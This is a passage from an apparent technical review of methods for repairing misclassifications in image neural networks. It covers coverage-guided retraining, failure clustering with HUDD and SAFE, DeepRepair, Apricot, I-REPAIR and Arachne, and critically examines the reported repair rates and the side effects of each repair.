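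Dong and colleagues conclude that retraining on tests that raise coverage does not necessarily improve robustness. Their evidence is the correlation between coverage gains and robustness gains across 75 retrained networks. That correlation could be close to zero even if all 75 networks had become more robust by similar amounts. The result is therefore evidence against using coverage to choose retraining images, but it does not show that retraining itself fails.

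On CIFAR-10, the retrained networks that best preserved the original network's performance also tended to gain more in CLEVER score. The correlation was moderate and did not appear on MNIST. It suggests that protecting existing behaviour and improving robustness need not conflict, although it does not show that one causes the other.

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, extended the question from small classifiers to YOLOv3, a network they used to draw boxes around people in photographs of crowds. They searched for failures with natural alterations, which changed brightness, colour, sharpness and position, and with Daedalus, an adversarial attack that floods the output with false boxes. An altered image counted as a failure if the network's score on it fell to 60% or less of its score on the original, or 30% or less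 in a stricter version. For most of the retrained networks, the altered image also had to raise coverage.

| Failures used for retraining | Gain on adversarial images, with coverage rule | Gain on adversarial images, without it | Gain on corrupted images, with coverage rule | Gain on corrupted images, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural alterations | 60.3% | 63.5% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial attack | 63.5% | 67.2% | 35.9% | 36.4% |

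The gains are relative to the original network's score. They were slightly larger without the coverage rule in every column, so the rule made no visible contribution. The differences between averages mean little, though, because each average without the rule comes from only two networks, and gains on adversarial images ranged from 51% to 66% among the eight networks retrained on natural failures with the rule.

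The table also contains a cross-generator result that looks much better than the one from DeepHunter and PGD. Averaged over all ten networks in each group, retraining on natural failures raised the score on adversarial images from 28.7% to about 46%, and retraining on adversarial failures raised it to about 47%. Retraining on natural failures therefore seems to have repaired adversarial failures almost as well as retraining on adversarial failures did.

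This result is hard to interpret for two reasons. Pavlitskaya and colleagues added both the altered image and its unaltered original to the training data for each failure, and the first network had not trained on those originals. The retrained networks also improved by about 26% on ordinary test images, which suggests that more data or some other difference in training contributed to the result. They did not retrain a comparison network with the extra photographs alone. They also made the adversarial test images in advance and did not remake them for each retrained network, so any substantial retraining might have made those images less effective, whatever data was added.

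### Where repairs do transfer

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer between generators that make similar changes. They drew retraining images from three pools: one made with FGSM and PGD, one with the coverage-guided ADAPT, and one with RobOT. They tested every retrained network on FGSM and PGD failures made from separate test images. The experiment covered four image classifiers, each with its own dataset.

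They were mainly interested in how to choose from a pool. Their tool CLOVER favours failures whose close neighbours the network also gets wrong in the same way. It makes slightly altered copies of a failure and averages the probability that the network gives to the original wrong label:

contextual confidence = average probability of the wrong label over the nearby copies

If the network gives three copies probabilities of 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, the average is 0.57. A high value suggests that the failure belongs to a region of wrong answers, so correcting it may correct many others. Choosing failures this way beat random choice in all 84 comparisons. On the FGSM and PGD test images, the average advantage was 7.2 percentage points when the retraining images came from the same two attacks, 4.9 when they came from ADAPT and 4.7 when they came from RobOT. RobOT's own rule, which chooses failures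 with a spread of loss values, beat random choice in only 39 of the 84 comparisons.

In a further experiment, each tool generated its own retraining images. Those from ADAPT and RobOT also raised accuracy on the FGSM and PGD test images, but the gains from CLOVER's images were 67% to 129% larger than those from ADAPT's and 48% to 100% larger than those from RobOT's. So retraining on a coverage-guided generator's failures can help against gradient-based attacks. Unlike DeepHunter, however, ADAPT makes small pixel changes much like those of the attacks. Wang and colleagues also tested on the same stored images before and after retraining, so they measured resistance to old attacks, not to new ones aimed at the repaired network.

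In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) repaired networks without retraining them. Their method compares neuron activity on normal and attacked images, then moves the activity of selected neurons towards its usual value on normal images, or switches off neurons that activate only under attack. They made a separate repair for each of six attacks and tested every repair against all six. The table gives the accuracy of an MNIST classifier as rounded percentages.

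| Attack used for the repair | Tested on FGSM | PGD | APGD-DLR | SPSA | Square | SIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 6 | 4 | 41 | 4 | 38 | 53 |
| FGSM | 73 | 74 | 50 | 80 | 41 | 73 |
| PGD | 74 | 75 | 50 | 80 | 39 | 70 |
| APGD-DLR | 9 | 6 | 63 | 10 | 57 | 69 |
| SPSA | 71 | 72 | 25 | 88 | 28 | 65 |
| Square | 9 | 6 | 62 | 10 | 58 | 69 |
| SIT | 73 | 57 | 53 | 12 | 48 | 79 |

Ben Hmida and colleagues found that a repair based on FGSM worked as well against PGD as one based on PGD, but hardly helped against Square. A repair based on SPSA lowered accuracy under APGD-DLR from 41% to 25%. If they had tested the SPSA repair only on SPSA and PGD, it would have seemed to work generally. The damage did not show up in accuracy on unaltered images, which was 97.7% before repair and between 95.9% and 97.6% after every repair.

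The attacks' search methods do not predict which repairs transfer. FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR use the network's gradients, while SPSA, Square and SIT do not need access to its weights. In the table, however, FGSM, PGD and SPSA form one group, and APGD-DLR and Square form another. Before any repair, the first three reduced accuracy to 6% or less, while the other two left it near 40%, so the groups may partly reflect attack strength. APGD-DLR is normally a stronger attack than PGD, so its milder effect here may come from its settings.

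On CIFAR-10, the repairs transferred less evenly. With ResNet18, a larger classifier, the repair based on SIT reduced accuracy under SPSA from 24% to 7%. Ben Hmida and colleagues describe the transfer overall as partial and strongest among simple attacks.

Research on adversarial training had already found mixed results. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Daniel Kang and colleagues tested adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on 32 attacks of five types. Training against one type did not always protect a network against the others and sometimes made it more vulnerable to them. They recommended testing with many types and sizes of alteration, because testing with a single size can be misleading about how well protection transfers between types.

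Combining failures from several generators, the obvious response, involves trade-offs in robustness. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), proved that in a simple statistical setting a network must give up some robustness to one type of alteration to gain robustness to another. They found similar trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where networks trained against several attacks together did not match the robustness of networks trained against each attack alone. Guo and colleagues describe a related 2024 result by Yuan and others, who found that fine-tuning on generated failures made networks more fragile. Yuan and others attributed this to conflicts between the properties of the added images, which adding more failures of the same kinds would not resolve.

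## Fine-tuning guided by an analysis of the failures

A developer who collects failures from a customer's cameras instead of a test generator may have only a few hundred, which is usually too few to train on directly, and someone has to label each one. In several methods, the developer instead works out what the failures have in common, such as fog or a half-closed eye, and trains the network on more plentiful images that share it. Some methods also use the analysis to decide which weights to change and in which direction.

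### Underfitting and overfitting

*PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues) describes two dangers of fine-tuning on a few failures. One is underfitting, where the original data dominates and the network keeps making the same mistakes. If a developer adds 1,000 failures to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the failures make up only about 2% of the enlarged set, so training can lower the average loss without correcting many of them. Copying the failures many times gives them more weight but increases the second danger, overfitting, where the network learns incidental features of the failures. If most of the mislabelled stop signs stand in front of a brick wall, the network may learn to identify stop signs by the bricks.

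*MODE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a digit classifier that did badly on the digit 1. Training it on all the 1s it had misclassified lowered its test accuracy from 81% to 77%. Training on 500 other images of 1, chosen by analysing the errors, plus 1,500 random images raised it to 91%. With 40,000 images from a GAN, over 4,000 of them 1s, it reached 87%. The example shows that training on the failures alone can make a network worse. It doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing images by analysing the errors, because the sets differ in size and the paper doesn't report a result for 2,000 random images.

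### Choosing images by the neurons behind an error

MODE, the method that Ma and colleagues used, looks for neurons that contribute more to wrong answers than to right ones. They cut the network off after one of its hidden layers, freeze the weights before the cut and train a new output layer on top. The weights of this new layer show how strongly each neuron counts for or against each class. Ma and colleagues calculate this importance separately for images that the network correctly labels as 1 and for images that it wrongly labels as 1, then subtract:

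difference for a neuron = importance in wrong answers − importance in right answers

A neuron with a large positive difference responds to something that makes other digits look like a 1. MODE scores each available image by multiplying each neuron's activity by that neuron's difference and adding the results. It corrects this kind of error by favouring genuine 1s that barely activate the misleading neurons, so that training reduces their influence. The selected images need not be failures. Ma and colleagues mix one selected image with three random ones, because too many high-priority images could lower accuracy.

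MODE was tested on 29 networks. On simple tasks such as digit recognition, it raised average accuracy from 75% to 93%. Training on generated images reached 85% and took 11 times as long. In *Plum*, Zhang and Chan object that MODE and similar methods keep whichever repaired network scores best on the test set, which would make the reported gains too high.

### A small example of clustering by cause

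MODE starts from a class that the network handles badly, but failures within one class can have different causes. Suppose a road-sign classifier labels six stop signs as 60 km/h speed-limit signs. A developer measures the brightness of each photograph, from 0 to 1, and the fraction of the sign that is covered.

| Failure | Brightness | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.00 |
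| C | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| F | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The distance between A and B is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07, while the distance between A and D is √(0.65² + 0.50²), or about 0.82. A clustering algorithm that repeatedly merges the closest groups will first form two clusters, one containing A, B and C and the other containing D, E and F. All six failures belong to the same misclassification type, but three of the photographs are dark and the other three show partly covered signs.

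The clusters suggest that the failures have two causes. The developer can test this by fine-tuning the network on new photographs of dark stop signs. If the causes are separate, the network should then correctly label other dark stop signs that it used to mislabel, but far fewer of the covered ones. If it fixes both kinds of error equally often, the clusters may share a cause, or the extra training may have helped in some general way. If it improves only on the dark signs it trained on, the repair is overfitted.

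A repair rate can be high even when one cluster of failures remains unrepaired. If 90 out of 100 failures are dark signs, a repair that does nothing for covered signs can still reach 90%. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about choosing tests. In its example, ten inputs with seven near-identical failures reveal less about a network than ten inputs with four failures of different kinds.

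### HUDD and SAFE

A developer rarely knows in advance that brightness is worth measuring. HUDD, a method that Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, developed with a supplier of car sensors, clusters failures by what happened inside the network. It works as follows:

1. For each failure in the test set, HUDD calculates how much every neuron contributed to the wrong output. It starts at the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's share of the responsibility among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they supplied. The resulting grid of numbers for a layer is called a heatmap.
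2. It measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps and merges similar failures into clusters. It does this for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.
3. Engineers look at a few images from each cluster to work out the cause.
4. The engineers collect a large set of new, unlabelled images. HUDD assigns each image to the cluster that contains the most similar failure, closest matches first, until the cluster is full.
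5. The engineers label only the selected images. HUDD then duplicates images from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, so that rare causes also influence the training.
6. Training continues from the existing weights, on the original data plus the selected images.

The limit in step 4 is necessary because every image has a nearest failure, including images that the network handles well. HUDD sets it by assuming that the network fails as often on new images as on test images, and for the same reasons:

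images for a cluster = 0.3 × test set size × error rate × cluster's share of the failures

Fine-tuning a network that estimates where a driver is looking required labelling 1,615 of 72,500 new images. The network classifies gaze into eight directions. In one cluster of failures the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. Another cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead. Retraining can't fix those failures, because the network has no output for that direction.

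Fahmy and colleagues checked the clusters using simulated images, whose settings they knew, and listed in advance the conditions likely to cause errors. In three networks, 57% to 88% of the clusters matched a condition on the list. Two clusters of head-pose failures matched none of them. These clusters showed faces with visible white teeth, which the training images lacked.

They then retrained six networks to compare HUDD with random selection. For the random baseline, they labelled the same number of randomly chosen new images and trained either on all of them or only on those the network got wrong. The table gives the better of the two results.

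| Task | Failures clustered | New images labelled | Accuracy before | After, random selection | After, HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 1,615 | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 160 | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 481 | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 502 | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 704 | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
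| Eyeglasses | 838 | 258 | 84.12% | 97.04% − 0.37 = 96.67% | 97.04% |

HUDD did better than random selection every time, but only by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, so random selection achieved most of the same improvement. For traffic signs, training on an average of 53 misclassified images, duplicated to make 1,860, already gave 92.63%. Fahmy and colleagues did not measure how much of the gain came from further training alone.

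Fahmy and colleagues also used the same test set to guide the repair and to measure the repaired networks' accuracy. No test image entered the training data, but HUDD used failures in the test set to select new training images. Random selection did not use these failures, so part of HUDD's small advantage may come from fitting the test set.

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) presents SAFE, a variant that needs no access to the network's neurons. SAFE uses a separate, pretrained image network to extract features from the images that caused failures, then compresses those features and clusters them. This saves time and memory, but because the features come from another network, a cluster may contain images that look alike but caused failures for different reasons.

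Both methods also support safety analysis. Engineers can use a cluster to choose a countermeasure outside the network, such as a second camera at another angle. The tool paper *HUDD* (2022) adds that retraining on images chosen this way helps a company show that it has acted on known errors, as the car safety standard ISO/PAS 21448 encourages.

### Testing whether clusters have separate causes

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), an earlier paper from the DeepGD team, tested the prediction that a repair for one cluster should correct other failures in that cluster. It used two CIFAR-10 classifiers, a 12-layer network and ResNet20. As in SAFE, each failure was described with a pretrained image network, but the description also included the true class and the class the classifier had chosen. This produced 187 clusters for the first classifier and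 177 for the second.

For each of the ten largest clusters, they retrained the classifier on the original training data plus a random 85% of the cluster, then tested it on the other 15%. They repeated this five times with different random splits. On average, retraining the 12-layer network corrected 67% of held-out failures from the same cluster and 28% of failures in other clusters. For ResNet20, the figures were 69% and 30%.

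The gap of about 39 points supports the clustering. The 28–30% in other clusters may be due to related causes, as the researchers suggest, or just to retraining, whose effect they did not measure separately.

Two features of the experiment weaken the result. First, the researchers formed the clusters from failures in both the training and test sets, then retrained the network using the whole original training set. Unless they removed the training images from the held-out 15%, the network was retrained on some of the images used to evaluate it. This overlap would raise the scores for other clusters too, so it affects the repair rates themselves more than the gap between them.

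The second problem is that fine-tuning could correct a cluster's held-out failures whatever had caused them. Because the true and predicted classes helped to form the clusters, many clusters probably contain mostly one misclassification type. Fine-tuning on dozens of cat images that the network had classified as dogs could make it predict "cat" more often, which would also correct the held-out cats. A better comparison would use failures of the same misclassification type from other clusters. The researchers would also need to report the break rate on dogs, since a network that predicts "cat" more often will mislabel some of them.

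### Copying the corruption onto training images

When failures come from fog, noise or a blurred lens, a developer can reproduce the corruption on the original training images, which already have labels. FSGMix estimates the distribution of the failures with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a set of points as several overlapping clusters. It then draws samples from that distribution and uses them to alter training images.

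*DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) uses style transfer, a technique that redraws one image in the visual style of another. Given a clear photograph of a dog and a foggy image on which the network failed, it produces a foggy photograph of the dog. DeepRepair first groups the failures into five clusters, and is more likely to take the style from images near the centre of a cluster. It then combines the style with ordinary alterations such as rotation, and blends the result with the original photograph. This mixing follows AugMix, an existing data augmentation method, and makes it harder for the network to overfit to one corruption.

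For every training image, DeepRepair makes two altered copies and trains the network on this loss:

total loss = ordinary loss on the original + λ × disagreement between the outputs for the original and the two copies

The number λ sets how much the disagreement counts. The first term preserves performance on clear images, and the second rewards the network for giving the same answer when the image is corrupted.

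Yu and colleagues repaired three CIFAR-10 classifiers. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, to the 10,000 test photographs and collected the failures. For each corruption, they used 1,000 failures for the repair and measured the repair rate on the remaining 3,614 to 27,218. The table compares average repair rates over the 15 corruptions with those of AugMix, which they trained on the original data and the same 1,000 failures.

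| Network | AugMix | DeepRepair |
|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 39% | 55% |
| DenseNet | 57% | 64% |
| WideResNet | about 70% | 70% |

Copying the failures' style helped AllConvNet a lot but did not help WideResNet. FSGMix, which the comparison lists as "Few-shot", corrected only 6–19% of the failures. Guessing at random among ten classes would correct about 10%, so beating FSGMix in this experiment means little. Clustering the failures raised DeepRepair's average by one to three points.

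The failures used for repair and for testing were different images, but some probably came from the same photographs, since a network can fail on one photograph at several strengths of fog. This overlap matters less for DeepRepair than for ordinary retraining, because DeepRepair uses only the style of the failures and does not train on their labels. However, the test covers only the type of corruption DeepRepair took the style from, at strengths also available for the repair.

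Yu and colleagues also tested each repaired AllConvNet on the other corruptions and found similar gains. This benefits users, but it is evidence against the idea that DeepRepair corrects a specific cause. If a repair based on fog helps about as much with noise, the network may have become less sensitive to corruption in general. Accuracy on clear images did not fall, and it rose for DenseNet and WideResNet, but these are net figures, so the break rate remains unknown.

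Other methods depend on different resources. HybridRepair suits a developer who has many unlabelled images from the field but can label only a few. It selects images for labelling from areas where the network fails and training data is sparse. MetaRepair uses experience from earlier repairs to learn how to make new ones.

### Steering the weights with smaller networks

The analysis can also guide direct changes to the weights. Zhang and Chan's earlier method, Apricot, compares the faulty network with copies trained on parts of the data. The copies start from the same partly trained network, so a weight in one corresponds to the same weight in another. For each training image that the faulty network gets wrong, Apricot separates the copies that classify it correctly from those that don't, and averages the weights of each group. It then uses these averages to adjust the faulty network, trains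 it for a few more epochs on the full training set, and moves on to the next failure.

Zhang and Chan give three rules for the adjustment, where α and β are small step sizes:

- new weight = old weight + α × (average in the correct copies)
- new weight = old weight + α × (average in the correct copies) − β × (average in the incorrect copies)
- new weight = old weight − β × (average in the incorrect copies)

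Suppose a weight is 0.50, its average is 0.70 in the correct copies and 0.40 in the incorrect ones, and both step sizes are 0.1. The combined rule gives 0.50 + 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.53, a small move in the direction from the incorrect average to the correct one. The first rule is harder to justify as written, because it can move a weight away from the correct copies' average. If that average is 0.30, the rule raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.53.

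Apricot needs no new images, but the failures it uses come from the training set, so it addresses errors that remain after ordinary training more than failures under new conditions in the field. Fahmy and colleagues put its accuracy gain at under 2%, some of which could come from the additional epochs. In Plum, Zhang and Chan try all three rules and a fourth on each network, and report average gains in test accuracy of 2.49% on CIFAR-10 and 3.11% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Plum ranks the rules by their results on both validation and test images, then returns the candidate with the highest test accuracy. It therefore only partly avoids the problem that Zhang and Chan identify in earlier work, and its reported gains are probably too high as well.

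### Training only the weights that matter for the failures

Apricot adjusts every layer, which can make correct predictions wrong. *Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data* (Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2022) introduced I-REPAIR, which uses gradients to find weights that matter more for the failures than for inputs the network already handles correctly, and trains only those weights.

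The effect of a small change in a weight on the loss is roughly the slope times the change. Suppose one weight has a slope of 0.8 on the failures and 0.1 on the correct inputs. Moving it by 0.1 in the right direction lowers the loss on the failures by about 0.08 and changes the loss on the correct inputs by only about 0.01. Moving another weight, with a slope of 0.9 on both groups, by the same amount would lower the loss on the failures by about 0.09 but could raise the loss on the correct inputs by as much. I-REPAIR would choose the first weight. The estimate holds only for small changes, and it may be inaccurate for correct inputs unlike those used to calculate the slopes.

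I-REPAIR does not need the original training set, which helps developers who obtained a trained network from someone else. Henriksen and colleagues report that it repaired misclassifications with up to 90% less loss of accuracy than other repair methods. In the best case, it would lose half a percentage point where another method lost five. This figure measures how well I-REPAIR preserves existing behaviour. Henriksen and colleagues define the task as correcting a fixed list of misclassified inputs, so a repaired network can meet their definition of success and still misclassify similar inputs, such as another dark stop sign.

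## Searching for new weights: Arachne and its variants

I-REPAIR picks out the weights that matter most for the failures and then trains them in the usual way. Arachne, developed by Sohn and colleagues, also picks out a few weights, but instead of training them, it tries thousands of combinations of new values and keeps those that work best on a set of failures and correctly handled inputs. The idea for this kind of search comes from program repair tools such as GenProg. Arachne outputs a weight patch, a short list of new values for a network that otherwise stays the same.

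Arachne has two versions. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced the first, which changes only weights that lead into the output layer. The 2022 version can change weights in any layer, and it uses a different search algorithm and formula for judging patches.

### Choosing the weights

The 2022 version gives every weight two scores. The first, gradient loss, is the size of the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The second, forward impact, measures how much the weight contributes to the output. For a weight that connects neuron i to neuron j in the next layer:

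forward impact = (activity of i × weight ÷ total input to j) × (slope of the output with respect to j's activity)

The first factor is the share of neuron j's input that arrives through this weight, and the second is how strongly neuron j affects the output. Sohn and colleagues use both scores because a weight with a steep slope may carry little signal. The search would then have to change that weight drastically to correct a failure, with more risk of disrupting the network's behaviour on other inputs.

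Arachne calculates each score twice, once on the failures and once on an equally large random sample of correct inputs. It combines the two results like this:

combined score = score on failures ÷ (1 + score on correct inputs)

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also gives the gradient loss on correct inputs little influence when that loss is small. Suppose one weight has a gradient loss of 0.010 on the failures and 0.100 on the correct inputs, and another has 0.009 and 0.001. Their combined scores are 0.0091 and 0.0090, so the first weight ranks higher, although its gradient loss is ten times as large on the correct inputs as on the failures.

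Arachne then keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both combined scores, a set known as the Pareto front. If four weights score (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.7), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.8), it drops only the third, which the second beats on both scores. The number of weights kept therefore varies, averaging 11.6 for a CIFAR-10 network, 14.3 for a GTSRB network (photographs of German traffic signs) and 7.6 for a Fashion-MNIST network (small pictures of clothes). The Fashion-MNIST network has 79,400 weights, so Arachne changed about one in 10,000.

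To test the localisation, Sohn and colleagues damaged one weight at a time, adding random noise until at least 0.1% of the network's outputs changed, and checked how highly Arachne ranked it. On Fashion-MNIST, the damaged weight ranked above 99.5% of the others on average, compared with 92.4% for gradient loss alone and 47% for a random order. That average still places about 400 of the 79,400 weights above the damaged one, and Arachne changes only about eight. The damaged weight may have ranked near the top in many runs, but ordinary errors in a trained network, unlike these, need not come from a single weight.

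### Searching for values

A candidate patch is a list of values, one for each chosen weight. Arachne starts with 100 candidates and draws their values from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the weights in the relevant layer. It improves them by differential evolution, which builds a challenger to each candidate from three others:

new value = value in the first + F × (value in the second − value in the third)

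F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. If the three candidates have the values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10 for some weight and F is 0.5, the new value is 0.20 + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.40. Each weight has a 70% chance of changing, and at least one always does. Arachne puts the new values into the network, runs the repair set through it and replaces the old candidate with the new one if the new one does at least as well. As the candidates become more alike, the search takes smaller steps. It stops after 100 generations, or sooner if the best candidate has not changed for ten. A full search tries about 10,000 patches.

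The 2019 version used particle swarm optimisation instead. In this method, each candidate moves through the space of possible values, drawn partly towards the best point it has visited and partly towards the best point any candidate has visited.

Both algorithms need a fitness formula to compare patches. In the 2022 version, an input scores 1 if the patched network labels it correctly, and otherwise:

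score = 1 ÷ (loss + 1)

fitness = sum of scores on formerly correct inputs + α × (sum of scores on failures)

The partial score rewards a patch for bringing the network closer to the right label. Once the label is right, the score stays at 1, so making the network more confident about inputs it already gets right doesn't raise the patch's fitness. The weight α, 10 by default, sets how much a failure counts compared with a correct input. If correcting a failure raises its score by as much as breaking a correct input lowers that input's score, a patch can break nine correct inputs for every failure it corrects and still raise its fitness.

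Arachne draws its starting values at random, so the network's original values are not among the candidates, and the best patch may be no better than no patch. For one kind of traffic-sign error, the patched network made slightly more errors of that kind than the original, even on the inputs used for the repair.

### How well the patches generalise

Sohn and colleagues took failures from the test set to simulate errors found after a network is deployed. They split the test set in half, let Arachne use one half to choose which weights to change and search for new values, and evaluated the patches on the other half. Each patch targeted one type of misclassification. The table shows the most common type in each dataset.

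| Dataset | Error | Seen failures fixed | Unseen failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cat taken for dog | 83% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Shirt taken for T-shirt | 75% | 59% |
| GTSRB | One sign taken for another | 53% | 47% |

These patches do not overfit badly. For the ten most common types of error on CIFAR-10, they fixed between 47% and 78% of unseen failures, and on average the repair rate on unseen failures was 88% of the rate on seen ones. Results on traffic signs varied widely, from a 15% increase in errors to a complete fix. Each type of traffic-sign error had fewer than 20 failures in the half used for repair, which gave the search few examples.

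Another experiment compared Arachne with Apricot, Zhang and Chan's method, on the three most common types of error in each of five networks. Over these 15 combinations, Arachne fixed 61.3% of unseen failures and Apricot fixed 10.2%. These percentages measure the drop in errors of the targeted type, so a cat image previously misclassified as "dog" would count as fixed even if the repaired network classified it as "frog".

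The comparison also favours Arachne, because Apricot aims to raise overall accuracy. Sohn and colleagues adapted Apricot to respond only to the targeted error, but they also cut its additional training from 20 epochs to five and ran it once per error, compared with 30 times for Arachne. On one CIFAR-10 network, Apricot raised test accuracy by 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points, while Arachne lowered it by 1.1 to 2.4. Arachne lowered test accuracy in 13 of the 15 cases, and the average change was a loss of about 0.8 points. Arachne was much faster, taking 2 to 23 minutes compared with 1.5 to 10 hours for Apricot.

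Sohn and colleagues also tried ordinary training on the weights that Arachne had chosen, with the failures weighted by α. It almost never changed the number of targeted errors. They suggest that gradient descent gets stuck where the loss is uneven, while differential evolution can jump past those regions. If so, the search itself contributes to Arachne's repairs, beyond the choice of weights, although ordinary training might have done better with different settings.

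### The price of a targeted repair

With α at 10, the patch for cats misclassified as dogs raised accuracy on cats by about 40 percentage points and lowered accuracy on dogs by about 37. With α at 1, accuracy rose by only 5.7 points on cats and fell by only 3.8 on dogs. On Fashion-MNIST, the trade-off at α = 10 was worse, as accuracy rose by 19 points on shirts and fell by 24 on T-shirts.

The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images of each class, so each half should contain about 500 cats and 500 dogs. The 40-point rise therefore means about 200 more cats labelled correctly, and the 37-point fall means about 185 fewer dogs. But the original network had mistaken only about 104 of the 500 cats for dogs, and the patch fixed about 74 of those errors, so well over 100 of the newly recognised cats must have had some other wrong label before. The patch seems to have made the network more likely to label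 images "cat" in general.

The same experiment, with the same default setting, produced both the 71% repair rate and the loss of 185 correct dog classifications. The repair rate doesn't measure that loss, and overall accuracy would barely change because the gain in correct cat classifications almost offsets it.

### A learned distinction or a moved boundary

There are two ways to fix a network that labels a picture of a cat as a dog. The network could get better at telling the two animals apart, by responding more to some feature that cats have and dogs lack. Or it could label pictures as cats on less evidence.

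The second way changes only one number. A classifier's last layer calculates a score for each class, and the highest score wins. Each score includes a constant called the bias, which is the same for every image. Suppose the dog score exceeds the cat score by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.5 on four mislabelled cats, and by 0.6, 1.2, 3.0 and 4.0 on four correctly labelled dogs. Raising the cat bias by 1 corrects the labels of two cats but makes one dog's label wrong. Raising it by 2 corrects three cats' labels but makes two dogs' labels wrong. Either change moves the boundary between the classes, but the network still ranks the eight images in the same order from most doglike to most catlike.

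A repair of this kind would generalise very well to unseen failures, because mislabelled cats in the held-out half are about as close to the boundary as those in the repair half, and the same shift corrects about the same share of both. A high repair rate on unseen failures therefore rules out memorisation, but it cannot show that the network has learned to tell cats from dogs.

Changing a few weights can have nearly the same effect as changing the bias. When a patch changes the weight between a neuron and the cat output, the cat score changes by the weight change times the neuron's activity. The patch therefore works like a change of bias if the neuron is about equally active on most images, but it helps the network distinguish cats from other images if the neuron is active mainly on cats.

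In 2019 experiments, Sohn and colleagues repaired a deliberately under-trained CIFAR-10 network 30 times, each time using five images of cats that it had misclassified as dogs, and counted the effects on unseen test images. On average, a patch corrected errors on 90 cats but introduced errors on 51 dogs, about 36 birds, deer, frogs and horses combined, and only five vehicles. This is roughly what would happen if the patch raised the cat score, since the network is more likely to confuse a cat with another animal than with a vehicle. Across all ten classes, a patch corrected an average of 106 images and introduced errors on 98.

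The average patch also corrected the classification of 13 dog images and caused 6 cat images to be misclassified, and raising the cat score by a constant can do neither. Some patches may have used a real difference between the animals, or a few of the 30 may have moved the boundary in the wrong direction. Still, Sohn and colleagues describe a patch as working by "shifting its internal priority, rather than via learning". They recommend patches as a stopgap until a developer can retrain the network properly.

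Neither version of the paper includes a simple control that would separate the two explanations. A developer could leave every weight unchanged and search only for a new value for the cat bias, using the same repair set and fitness formula. By varying α, the developer could compare how many correctly classified dogs each method causes the network to misclassify for a given number of unseen cats corrected. If Arachne causes clearly fewer of these errors, its patches contain some new distinction. If the two methods do equally well, Arachne's localisation and 10,000 trials have achieved no more than adjusting one number would.

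Another test would be to try to reduce opposite errors with a single patch. Dogs mistaken for cats were the second most common error on CIFAR-10, and a separate patch fixed 57% of the unseen ones. Moving the boundary between the two classes can reduce this error only by increasing the number of cats mistaken for dogs, so a single patch that substantially reduced both would have to make the network better at telling cats from dogs.

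### Repairing many kinds of failure at once

If patches mostly move boundaries, they should do worse on a mixture of errors, because no single shift corrects them all. In another experiment, Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne a random tenth of all test-set failures. On CIFAR-10, it fixed only 10.8% of the 277 failures it was given and 7.4% of all failures.

The paper reports the break rate in this experiment as 0.3% in its text but 3.1% in its table. The other figures show which is right. The network classified 72.49% of 10,000 test images correctly, so it started with about 2,750 errors and 7,250 correct answers.

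| How the weights were chosen | Errors fixed | Correct inputs broken | Net change, calculated | Net change, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne's localisation | 7.4% (about 204) | 3.1% (about 225) | −21 | −14 |
| Gradient loss alone | 11.7% (about 322) | 5.9% (about 428) | −106 | −103 |
| At random | 0.7% (about 19) | 0.1% (about 7) | +12 | +9 |

The net changes calculated from the table's break rates are close to the reported ones. A break rate of 0.3% would mean only about 22 broken inputs and a net gain of about 180, which contradicts the reported loss.

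Arachne's localisation did much less damage than gradient loss alone, but it still left the network slightly less accurate than before. Choosing weights at random gave the best net result because it changed almost nothing. These figures may be too favourable. Arachne used the whole test set here, so its fitness formula was supposed to protect all the correct inputs it broke.

Repairing failures one at a time can similarly harm other predictions. In the 2019 study, Sohn and colleagues took 20 failures of a fully trained CIFAR-10 network and repaired them in sequence, each time starting from the latest successful patch. Fifteen attempts succeeded, but accuracy on held-out images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a loss of roughly 115 correct predictions out of 5,000. The effects of individual patches varied a lot. One that corrected a horse labelled as a car also corrected more than 30 unseen images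 and raised overall accuracy slightly, although it made predictions for deer somewhat worse. Another, for a deer labelled as a bird, disrupted predictions for many classes.

### A fairness repair

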